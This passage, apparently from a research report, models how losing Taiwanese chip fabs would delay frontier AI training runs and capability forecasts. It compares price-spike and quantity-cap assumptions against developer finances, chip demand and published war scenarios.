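2. Chips go to whoever pays most.
3. The developer can finance the higher price.
4. Rivals value the chips less than the developer does.

If all four conditions hold, the leading developer pays more and continues its training run, as in the price-spike model, even though the quantity of chips is capped worldwide.

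### How long one run stays small

Suppose a training run needs 10 of the 100 units of new compute that the world would have made in a year. That is a plausible size for a run in 2026 or 2027, since 10 units are 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about four times Dean's figure for the run that ended in February 2026. The fab loss cuts the year's supply to 40 units, so the run needs a quarter of it instead of a tenth.

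One company already holds a share that large. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, although Google divides it among cloud customers, advertising and its own models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect the big AI companies to keep growing in the near term, even if chip production is slow, by capturing large fractions of the world's chips. In one study they cite, a single company owns between 10% and 40% of all data-centre AI chips at any time. They conclude that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues.

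That conclusion assumes that no fabs are lost, and a company can raise its share from 10% to 40% only once. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's total computing power at about fourfold. The table uses fourfold annual growth in the run's compute. For new chips, it uses Dean's growth rates of about 2.2 times a year without a fab loss and 1.35 times under a cap that still lets chips improve.

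| Years after the loss | Units one run needs | New units, no loss | Run's share | New units, capped | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 40 | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 223 | 18% | 54 | 74% |
| 2 | 160 | 496 | 32% | 73 | 219% |

Without better chips, the run needs all 40 units after exactly one year. Better chips delay this to about 15 months, or 13 months with fivefold growth. On any of these assumptions, outbidding everyone else allows about a year of growth.

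A developer would also have to stop well short of buying every new chip. If one company can get at most 40%, the run can grow from 10 units to 16, which is four months of growth at the old rate.

Chips already in data centres extend the limit somewhat. The example assumes about 150 installed units, so a 10-unit run would need only 7% of them. But if run size quadrupled every year, a run would need more than the entire stock in just under two years.

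Epoch AI described a similar limit when the world's compute is growing normally. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the world, they would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. If a fab loss stopped the world's stock from growing, one year of fourfold growth would take the same two companies from 20% to 80%.

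Defining a frontier-scale run by comparison with other runs makes the argument that a high bid can still buy one look stronger than it is. After a fab loss, every developer would be short of chips, so a 10-unit run might remain the world's largest for several years and keep the bidder at the frontier. But forecasts of AI ability depend on how much compute a run uses, and that amount would no longer be growing as fast as the forecasts assume.

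### Buying chips that someone else has

The largest sellers ration new chips at listed prices, so a high bid works best on chips that somebody already has. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI puts its cost at up to $15 billion a year. If all that money paid for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost $50,000 a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and had about a million H100-equivalents on average, or roughly $15,000 each. Anthropic agreed to pay at most about three times as much per H100-equivalent, and probably a good deal less, since the price includes part of Colossus 2.

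Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended share prospectus, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The prospectus states that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. So even in a market full of long contracts, a developer with money could get chips within months by paying extra.

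The same deals might not be available after a fab loss. xAI rented out Colossus 1 while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could expect to replace the chips it gave up. If new chips were scarce for years, xAI would have more reason to keep Colossus 1 for itself.

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they took the same share of the 40 units, about 12 would be left for everyone else. An independent developer would need most of those for a 10-unit run, unless it could rent some from a hyperscaler.

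OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their compute from these companies. But Google both rents chips to Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models. After a fab loss, Google would have to decide how much rent would make up for falling behind, and that could be more than Anthropic could pay.

### What the winning bid costs

A developer large enough to want a quarter of the supply also pushes up the price it pays. Suppose the developer used to spend 10 on 10 units, and the other buyers spent 90 and will go on spending 90 whatever the price. If the developer takes *q* of the 40 units, the others share 40 − *q*, so

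price = 90 ÷ (40 − *q*)

and the developer pays that price on each of its *q* units. To put this in dollars, Dean's forecast for the cost of owning an H100-equivalent implies about $20,000 in 2026. One unit then costs about $5 billion before the loss.

| Units the developer gets | Price (old price = 1) | Developer's spending | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | $50 billion |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | $150 billion |
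| 20 | 4.5 | 90 | $450 billion |
| 30 | 9 | 270 | $1.35 trillion |
| 36 | 22.5 | 810 | $4.05 trillion |

Keeping all 10 units costs three times the old budget, which now buys only 4. Doubling the run to 20 units triples the cost again, and no one could afford the purchases in the last rows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers' combined capital investment will be just over $1 trillion in 2027, less than one developer would need for 30 of the 40 units.

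The figures depend on how readily the other buyers give up chips. If their demand elasticity is 0.5 instead of 1, the price has to reach 9 for the developer to keep 10 units, and the developer pays $450 billion. With an elasticity of 2, a price of 1.7 is enough, and the developer pays about $87 billion. The lower figure is less likely because the evidence leans toward an elasticity below 1 in the short run.

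### Run costs compared with the money available

These sums look very large next to the usual estimates of what a training run costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Bengio and colleagues also give about $500 million for current frontier runs and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

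The estimates are lower partly because they count chip costs only for the months a run uses the chips, while the table above assumes the developer buys them outright. The 10-unit run is also larger than most of the runs behind the estimates. At the average of $15,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent, renting 2.5 million of them for eight months would cost about $25 billion.

Chips are also only part of the cost of a model. In older work on the cost of developing frontier models, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67%, research staff 29 to 49% and energy the rest. With those shares, tripling the price of hardware would multiply the total cost by 1.9 to 2.3. Hardware is probably a larger share now, because compute budgets have grown quickly.

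Developers have much more money than they did at the time of those runs. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

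The highest price multiple a budget could cover is the budget divided by the run's cost at the old price. The next table has one column for renting a run at $10 billion, the top of Bengio and colleagues' range, and one for buying the 10 units for $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The five hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, an average of about $125 billion a year each.

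| Source of money | Amount | Multiple for a $10 billion run | Multiple for buying $50 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, annual rate | $40 billion | 4 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 | $50 billion | 5 | 1 |
| One hyperscaler's yearly capital spending | $125 billion | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's cash and credit | $146.6 billion | 14.7 | 2.9 |

Each of them could therefore rent a $10 billion run at three times the old price. Buying the chips outright at three times their old price would cost slightly more than any of them has, even with no other spending.

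A developer also has to keep paying for the rest of its compute. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. If the price of all its compute rose to 2.5 times the old price, and it bought the same amount and earned the same revenue, it would lose about $15.6 billion a quarter, and its cash and credit would last a little over two years. At 6.25 times, they would last about eight months. Its long contracts would protect it from the higher prices for a while.

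OpenAI started from a weaker position. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported 2025 figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs from OpenAI's audited accounts.

### Borrowing against chips

The multiples above assume that a developer pays with its own money, but most would borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic did so. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annual revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion.

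The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can take the racks if it defaults. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. A similar arrangement raised about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

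Lenders relied on Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google supports the rents on the data centres. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest. Lenders asked 8.5% for the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't guarantee, which would also be repaid last in a default.

The interest rate makes little difference to the bill for a 10-unit run. Repaying $150 billion over five years would cost about $35 billion a year at 5.75% and $38 billion at 8.5%, and either is more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Finding lenders for that much, more than four times the TPU loan, is the harder problem.

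A fab loss would also change the value of the guarantees and the collateral. Broadcom relies on TSMC to make its chips, so its income would fall just when lenders most needed its guarantee. Google's guarantee would probably keep more of its value, because Google gets much of its income from advertising.

Racks that lenders already hold as collateral would become more valuable, making existing loans safer, but new loans would be riskier. If a lender financed chips at three times their old price and a blockade then ended, the chips could lose two-thirds of their value while the developer still owed most of the debt. Lenders would probably ask for a large down payment, so the developer's own cash would again limit how much it could spend.

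Some people in the industry think capital is already scarcer than chips. The Information made that case when introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, citing Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Raising money is part of the executives' job, so they might notice a shortage of capital before others do. Epoch puts the upfront cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion. At either figure, tripling chip prices would add tens of billions of dollars to each gigawatt, because servers make up about 60% of its total cost.

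### Whether the money survives a war

These budgets all come from a period of very fast growth. If a war over Taiwan caused a deep recession, developers would lose revenue and access to credit at the same time.

The hyperscalers are more exposed than their size suggests. In June, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would need savings or borrowed money to keep building at that pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the Nasdaq in November, and a war would probably close the market to new listings.

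Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to cover these promises, and that it could struggle to pay if demand levels off. Its quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, which is dangerous when a recession starts.

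Falling demand would, however, make chips cheaper. If the other buyers' spending falls from 90 to 45, the developer can keep its 10 units at a price of 1.5 and pay 15 instead of 30. If their spending falls to 30 or less, there are enough chips to meet demand, and the price returns to 1.

If the developer's budget also halves, from 10 to 5, total spending is 50, the price is 1.25 and the developer gets 4 units, the same as it would have got with its old budget and no recession. A recession that hits every buyer equally lowers the price but leaves each buyer's share unchanged, so it helps a developer only if its budget shrinks proportionally less than other buyers' budgets.

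This would favour companies with large cash reserves or income from other businesses, such as Google, over cloud companies that borrow to buy every chip. Governments could prevent such purchases, because in a war they would probably want more computing power for intelligence and weapons, and their budgets would not fall with everyone else's.

### Five developers and forty units

For one developer to win, the other bidders have to drop out first, and a large part of the market might. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the largest independent developer, used 10 to 15%. More than half of the total went to smaller language-model companies, image and video generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems.

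Some of those users would drop out quickly at three times the price, but others could afford it. Recommendation systems use a large share of Meta's chips because they bring in its advertising revenue. Meta could decide that these systems are worth more than another company's model.

The four other leading developers would be even harder to outbid. If each of the five wanted a run of 10 units, they would need 50 units, but the world would make only 40. At most four could have a run, and that would leave nothing for anyone else. The other four want the chips for much the same reasons as the first, since a developer that falls behind loses customers and staff. Their spending is also growing, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

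xAI's decision to rent out Colossus 1 does show that leading developers can value the same chips differently. One that had fallen behind might prefer the rent to another attempt at catching up. So the premise probably holds against some rivals, and the bidder would need only one or two of them to drop out.

### Paying users as bidders

Training also competes with a developer's own customers for chips, because a chip used for training can't serve their requests. Demand for inference seems to be growing faster than the capacity to supply it.

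Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all 3.4 million of them, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, served one large open model, Kimi K2.6. A chip serving a model has to do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, and the slower of the two limits its speed. Epoch calculated both speeds, then adjusted the results to match 111 real measurements.

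The number of tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on the length of the requests. They could produce about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, as a long programming session might. In either case, capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year as companies install more chips and the chips improve.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch used the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate of the total for all companies, both of which have grown about tenfold a year. It also estimated that the world would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta. That would be enough to strain today's chips on long requests. Epoch expects the price of using large models to rise and everyday users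 to move to smaller ones.

The estimate is uncertain, as Epoch admits, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and because price cuts explain some of the growth. Later evidence is mixed. A November item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times, so supply was doing better than the May estimate. Anthropic's prices also fell during the shortage. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Competition for customers may have kept prices down even though developers were short of chips.

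A fab loss would widen the gap. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing, capacity for agents would grow only by the factor by which it now outpaces compute, about 1.8 a year. Even that is an overestimate, because some of it comes from newer chips with faster memory. If demand grew tenfold, or even threefold, it would soon exceed capacity.

How much users would bid for a chip depends on how much revenue it earns by serving them. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 to earn $4.5 billion, or $1.67 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, inference would lose money once chips cost more than 1.67 times the old price, unless Anthropic charged more. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates margins of 83 to 89% on Anthropic's best models at list price. Each dollar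 of compute would then earn $6 to $9, and users could outbid almost anyone. The post leaves out free users and subscribers who use more than they pay for, so the real margin is probably lower.

Anthropic's customers have been willing to spend more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

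### Taking chips from users

A developer can avoid the market by moving its own chips from inference to training. It can limit how much each subscriber uses, as Anthropic did when it cut quotas at peak hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes sending easy questions to a smaller model by default, which is less visible.

At Anthropic's 2025 margin, a developer that moved $10 billion of compute from users to a training run would give up nearly $17 billion in sales. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, so serving fewer tokens would reduce its income almost at once. The developer would lose money it needs to finance its bid. In a recession, it might instead move research chips to paying users to stay solvent.

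A developer can free more compute for a training run by cutting research than by cutting inference. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs used a tenth of its research compute. If that share still holds, a developer that put all its research compute into one run could make it ten times larger. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that equals about 20 months of growth without buying more chips. But most of the other research compute goes to running experiments and producing training data that the final run depends on, so a developer that stopped this work would train a very large model with outdated methods.

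Even a high bid can't buy the use of some chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* the developer may not be able to move that compute to research.

### Enough chips on one network

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections to each other. A developer that bought 2.5 million H100-equivalents scattered across fifty cloud companies could not simply start a run on them.

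No single site was large enough for a 10-unit run at the end of 2025. Such a run would fill more than eight data centres the size of Colossus 1, and Anthropic's chips at Amazon's campus in Indiana came to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power by 2030, but the biggest sites they mention are planned at 1 to 2 gigawatts. They report that American companies are connecting data centres in different regions, and they think this will probably be enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts.

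Until those connections exist, a bidder needs to win whole data centres. It could still use scattered chips to serve its paying users, which would free its best-connected sites for training. This would work only if those sites are large enough and the software runs on both sets of chips. Anthropic, for example, rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and moving a large model between them takes engineering work.

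A developer with too few linked chips could run them for longer. Five units running for sixteen months do as much arithmetic as ten running for eight if the chips keep working, though someone else could release a better model in the meantime.

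## How much each representation moves a forecast date

A fab loss changes a forecast of AI ability mainly by delaying the training run expected to produce that ability. In the example below, the same loss delays the run by about eight months if it is modeled as a price spike, and by almost four years if it is modeled as a quantity cap. The example uses round numbers to show how the two models differ, not to predict a date.

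### One loss, two delays

Suppose the compute in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, because the developer triples its spending and price-performance improves by a third (3 × 1.33 is about 4). A forecaster expects some ability to arrive when a run reaches 16 times today's size, which is two years away at that rate. A fab loss then removes 60% of the world's supply of new AI chips.

In the price-spike model, chips cost 2.5 times as much from then on, and the developer goes on tripling its spending. After *t* years the run is 4^*t* ÷ 2.5 times today's size. It reaches 16 when 4^*t* = 40, so

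*t* = ln 40 ÷ ln 4 = 2.66 years

The delay is 0.66 years (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 4), the time fourfold annual growth takes to make up a factor of 2.5. It is the same whether the target is 16, 100 or 1,000 times today's size.

Under the quantity cap, the surviving plants supply 40% as much compute a year as all plants did before the loss. During the four-year rebuild, their output grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, mostly because chips improve. The developer keeps the same share of the chips throughout, and its training run grows fourfold a year again after the rebuild.

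| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run just after the loss | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Size after four years | 0.4 × 1.3^4 | 1.14 |
| Growth still needed | 16 ÷ 1.14 | 14 |
| Time to achieve it at 4 times a year | ln 14 ÷ ln 4 | 1.9 years |
| Total time to the target | 4 + 1.9 | 5.9 years |

The delay is 3.9 years. When the rebuilding ends, the developer's run is only 14% larger than it was before the loss.

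The developer can reach the target sooner by taking chips from others. If it quadruples its share at once, from 10% to 40% of new chips, and keeps it, the run is 1.6 times today's size just after the loss and 4.6 times four years later. It reaches the target 0.9 years after that, or 4.9 years after the loss. Quadrupling its share saves exactly one year because the run would normally take a year to quadruple. The developer can't do this again, because its share can't exceed 100%.

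For other values, the delay under a cap is

delay = ln(1 ÷ (*s* × *k*)) ÷ ln 4 + *R* × (1 − ln *g* ÷ ln 4)

Here *s* is the fraction of supply that survives, *k* is the factor by which the developer raises its share, *R* is the number of years the cap lasts, and *g* is the yearly growth of the surviving supply. In the example, the first term is 0.66 years, the same as the whole delay in the price-spike model. The second is 0.81 years for each year the cap lasts, or 3.24 years in total. The price-spike model therefore includes the initial drop in compute but leaves out the years of slow growth that follow.

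The price-spike model's earlier date would require more chips than plants under the cap could make. If the run took 10 of the world's 100 units before the loss, it would need 160 units at its target size. The price-spike model has it reaching that size 2.66 years after the loss, when plants under the cap would be making only about 80 units a year. A forecaster could still get the cap's date from a price, but if everyone's spending tripled each year, the price of a unit of compute would have to multiply by 2.3 each year, reaching 71 times its pre-loss level after four years.

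### Rebuild time against spending growth

The next table changes one assumption of the capped example at a time.

| Change to the example | Years to the target | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Rebuilding takes 2 years | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Rebuilding takes 6 years | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% of supply survives instead of 40% | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| The surviving supply doesn't grow at all | 6.7 | 4.7 |
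| The developer quadruples its share | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The run grows 2.2 times a year after the rebuilding, not 4 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Rebuilt plants restore the old path at once | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The rebuild time matters most. Estimates of how long it takes to build a new fab range from two to five years, and that range alone moves the delay by almost two and a half years. The number of plants that survive matters less. Halving the surviving supply adds only half a year, because fourfold annual growth makes up a factor of 2 in that time.

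The last two rows concern what happens once the new plants open. The example assumes that the run starts growing fourfold again from its reduced size. If the new plants instead brought compute back to where it would have been without the loss, the run would pass its target on the day they opened, but that would require years of missed expansion to arrive at once. Growth could also be slower than the example assumes. The Europe 2031 forecast has the world's AI compute growing only about 1.25 times a year by 2031 even without a war, so a developer that came out of a cap around then might not be able to resume fourfold growth.

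Spending growth matters in the other model. The next table varies it for the first four years, after which spending triples every year again.

| Yearly growth in spending for four years | Delay with a price spike | Delay with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 0.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| No growth | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |

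Under a hard quantity cap, spending that grows at the same rate for everyone only raises the price of chips. With a price spike, the delay ranges from about ten weeks to almost four years depending on the budget, so a forecaster who uses a spike needs a reliable estimate of wartime spending.

In the bottom row, a price spike with a frozen budget gives nearly the same delay as the cap, because the run then grows only as fast as price-performance improves. A forecaster whose model doesn't include the number of chips could therefore imitate a cap by raising the price once and holding spending flat until the plants are rebuilt. The frozen budget is not a prediction of actual spending, since developers might spend much more, with the extra going to scarcity rent.

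### The stock of chips

The example makes the size of a run proportional to the chips made that year, but developers train on all the chips they have, and counting the installed stock shortens the delay. In the earlier case, 150 units are installed and 30% of the stock retires each year. If annual additions start at 40 units and grow by a factor of 1.3 each year, the stock reaches about 210 units after four years. A developer with a constant share of the stock then has 1.4 times its old compute, compared with 1.14 in the original calculation, and the delay falls from 3.9 years to about 3.8. If owners keep old chips running longer, so that only 15% retire each year, the delay falls to about 3.5 years.

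Installed chips help much more in the first year, when they keep the developer's compute almost level while new supply drops by 60%. A run that was only a few months away when the fab was lost could probably go ahead on them. They do little for a target several years off, because they gradually wear out and the cap slows their replacement.

### If algorithms keep improving

The example also leaves out algorithmic progress. Suppose better algorithms triple the value of each FLOP every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and the two-year target becomes 144 times today's level. A price spike delays reaching it by about four months. Under the cap, effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, and the delay is 2.2 years, compared with 3.9 years without algorithmic progress.

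This assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same speed when they are short of chips, which is doubtful because they test ideas by training models, and that takes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what follows if compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. It measures ability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

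In the model Whitfill and his co-authors use, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves with the compute spent on experiments, but new ideas get harder to find as the field advances. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates. They show that, given the model, the horizon's growth rate must therefore be proportional to compute's, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

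In the illustration, a cap cuts yearly growth in compute from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.3, which is 19% of the old rate on the logarithmic scale the rule uses. A horizon that doubled every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, would then take about three years to double. A price spike leaves the growth rate unchanged and sets the developer back only once. Cutting training compute by 1% shortens the horizon by an estimated 0.45%, so a 60% loss of compute shortens it by about a third, or four months of growth at the old rate.

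For the illustration's target, the rule also gives a total delay of 3.6 years, much closer to the original 3.9 than to 2.2. The initial drop adds roughly 0.3 years, about half as much as before, because the loss doesn't erase algorithms that researchers already know. The slow years still add 3.2 years, because algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

The evidence for the rule is limited. The rule predicts that models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A common slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little data for their size. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive. If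 returns to compute do diminish, the delays they forecast get longer.

They also tested the assumption that only compute matters by adding human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff was still growing by a factor of 1.6 a year.

The paper bases its forecast of a slowdown on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028, and not on any event in Taiwan. It converts the dollars into FLOP by assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks come seven years later than the trend suggests. The calculation starts from spending and assumes a flat supply curve, so compute growth slows only because OpenAI plans to increase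 its spending more slowly. The web tool that accompanies the paper accepts a path of future compute in either dollars or FLOP. FLOP is the better choice for entering a fab loss as a cap, because the tool converts dollars at a price-performance that does not account for a war.

All of this could fail if AI systems took over enough of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study when progress would speed up without growth in outside inputs such as research staff and training compute. A developer under a cap would need something close to that to stay on its old path. In their model, progress speeds up this way if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since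 coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute. It is unclear whether it always will, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an acceleration if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether experiments do need more. A cap that started after AI systems had passed the 15% threshold might therefore cause a much shorter delay than one that started before.

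### Estimates of a war over Taiwan

Few people have included a war in a quantitative forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's and Davidson's models. The existing estimates of a war's effect come mostly from essays and forum posts, and nearly all of them model the loss as missing chips, usually implicitly.

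*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry for a forecasting essay prize, contains the most detailed argument about probability. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities, including a 70% chance that no war derails progress. To get that figure, they surveyed forecasts of an invasion of Taiwan and of wars between great powers, and estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042. They thought such a war would be about 75% likely to delay transformative AGI past 2042, which gives a 30% chance of derailment.

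In their description, the war caps the quantity of chips, and prices rise as a result. They expect TSMC's output for AI to be "drastically reduced for many years", and production to move slowly to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad, which have no free capacity. Prices would "skyrocket" as AI developers tried to outbid Apple and other buyers for the remaining chips.

The 75% chance that a war delays transformative AGI past the deadline depends heavily on whether the fab loss is modeled as a cap or a price spike. Suppose that without a war AGI would be equally likely to arrive in any year from 2033 to 2042, and that the war comes first. The cap's 3.9-year delay would push about 39% of those arrivals past the deadline, and the price spike's 0.66-year delay would push about 7%. The chance of avoiding derailment by war would then be 84% with the cap and 97% with the price spike, instead of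 70%. Reaching 75% would take a delay of seven and a half years, or arrival dates bunched near the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do expect arrival late in the period, and they advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use a substantially lower risk of derailment. Still, raising the 70% to 97% would lift their overall estimate only from 0.4% to just under 0.6%.

Readers of the essay objected that Samsung and Intel could take over, since Samsung was only about one generation of chips behind TSMC and Intel about two. But Nvidia would need time to adapt its designs and would have to bid for Samsung's lines, and Samsung would have to get out of commitments to other customers. Only new fabs could replace the full volume. The objection therefore supports assuming faster growth during the cap, but not dropping the cap. If Samsung and Intel let the surviving supply double every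 year instead of growing by a factor of 1.3, the delay in the example falls from 3.9 years to 2.7.

How much they could help also depends on when the war happens. If AI chips had already filled Samsung's best lines by then, Nvidia would have nowhere to move its production.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, posted in 2025, argues that forecasters should account for a war because it might come before advanced AI and for reasons unrelated to AI. The post quotes betting markets that put an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though it describes the first figure as a little high. It doesn't estimate the delay itself, but it cites two estimates of how long the industry would take to recover. In one, other firms take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and in the other, microprocessor production falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

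In the capped example, a rebuild time of 20 months gives a delay of 2 years. With a rebuild time of 15 years, the run reaches its target after 14 years, while the cap is still in force, and the delay is 12 years. The 15-year estimate would also mean a cut much deeper than 60%, so 12 years is too low. With a price spike, the rebuild time doesn't affect the delay, which would be eight months for both estimates.

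A forecaster unsure whether a war will happen has to weight the delay by the chance of losing the plants before the target. If that chance is one in three, the average forecast date moves by 1.3 years with the cap and by less than three months with the spike. Betting odds on an invasion are not the right probability to use here, because an invasion might not destroy the plants.

Only *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, also from 2025, includes a simulation. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) It takes its growth rates and two rival companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, from the *AI 2027* scenario. The invasion leaves both countries with only the chips they make at home, at most about 10% of the old world market. American companies' supply falls from over 90% of the world's output to 5 or 7.5%, a 12- to 18-fold drop. The American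 government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' computers, which multiplies its compute by 2.5.

If the invasion happens in November 2026, OpenBrain and DeepCent have each performed about 3 × 10^29 operations by late 2028, 41 months after the simulation starts in May 2025. The post is mainly about who wins the race and concludes that the United States would lose most of its lead, but it doesn't give the length of OpenBrain's delay. At the post's growth rates, with no invasion and no merger, OpenBrain would reach 3 × 10^29 operations after about 39 months, so the war delays it by about two months.

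That delay is surprisingly small for a loss of more than 90%, for three reasons. The merger makes up for much of the missing supply, OpenBrain's installed chips never wear out, and the code lets American chip production keep growing about 3.4-fold a year straight after the invasion. Production therefore returns to its pre-invasion level within two to two and a half years, although building new fabs would probably take longer. The simulation starts as a quantity cap but leaves out the years of slow growth that made up most of the delay in the example above.

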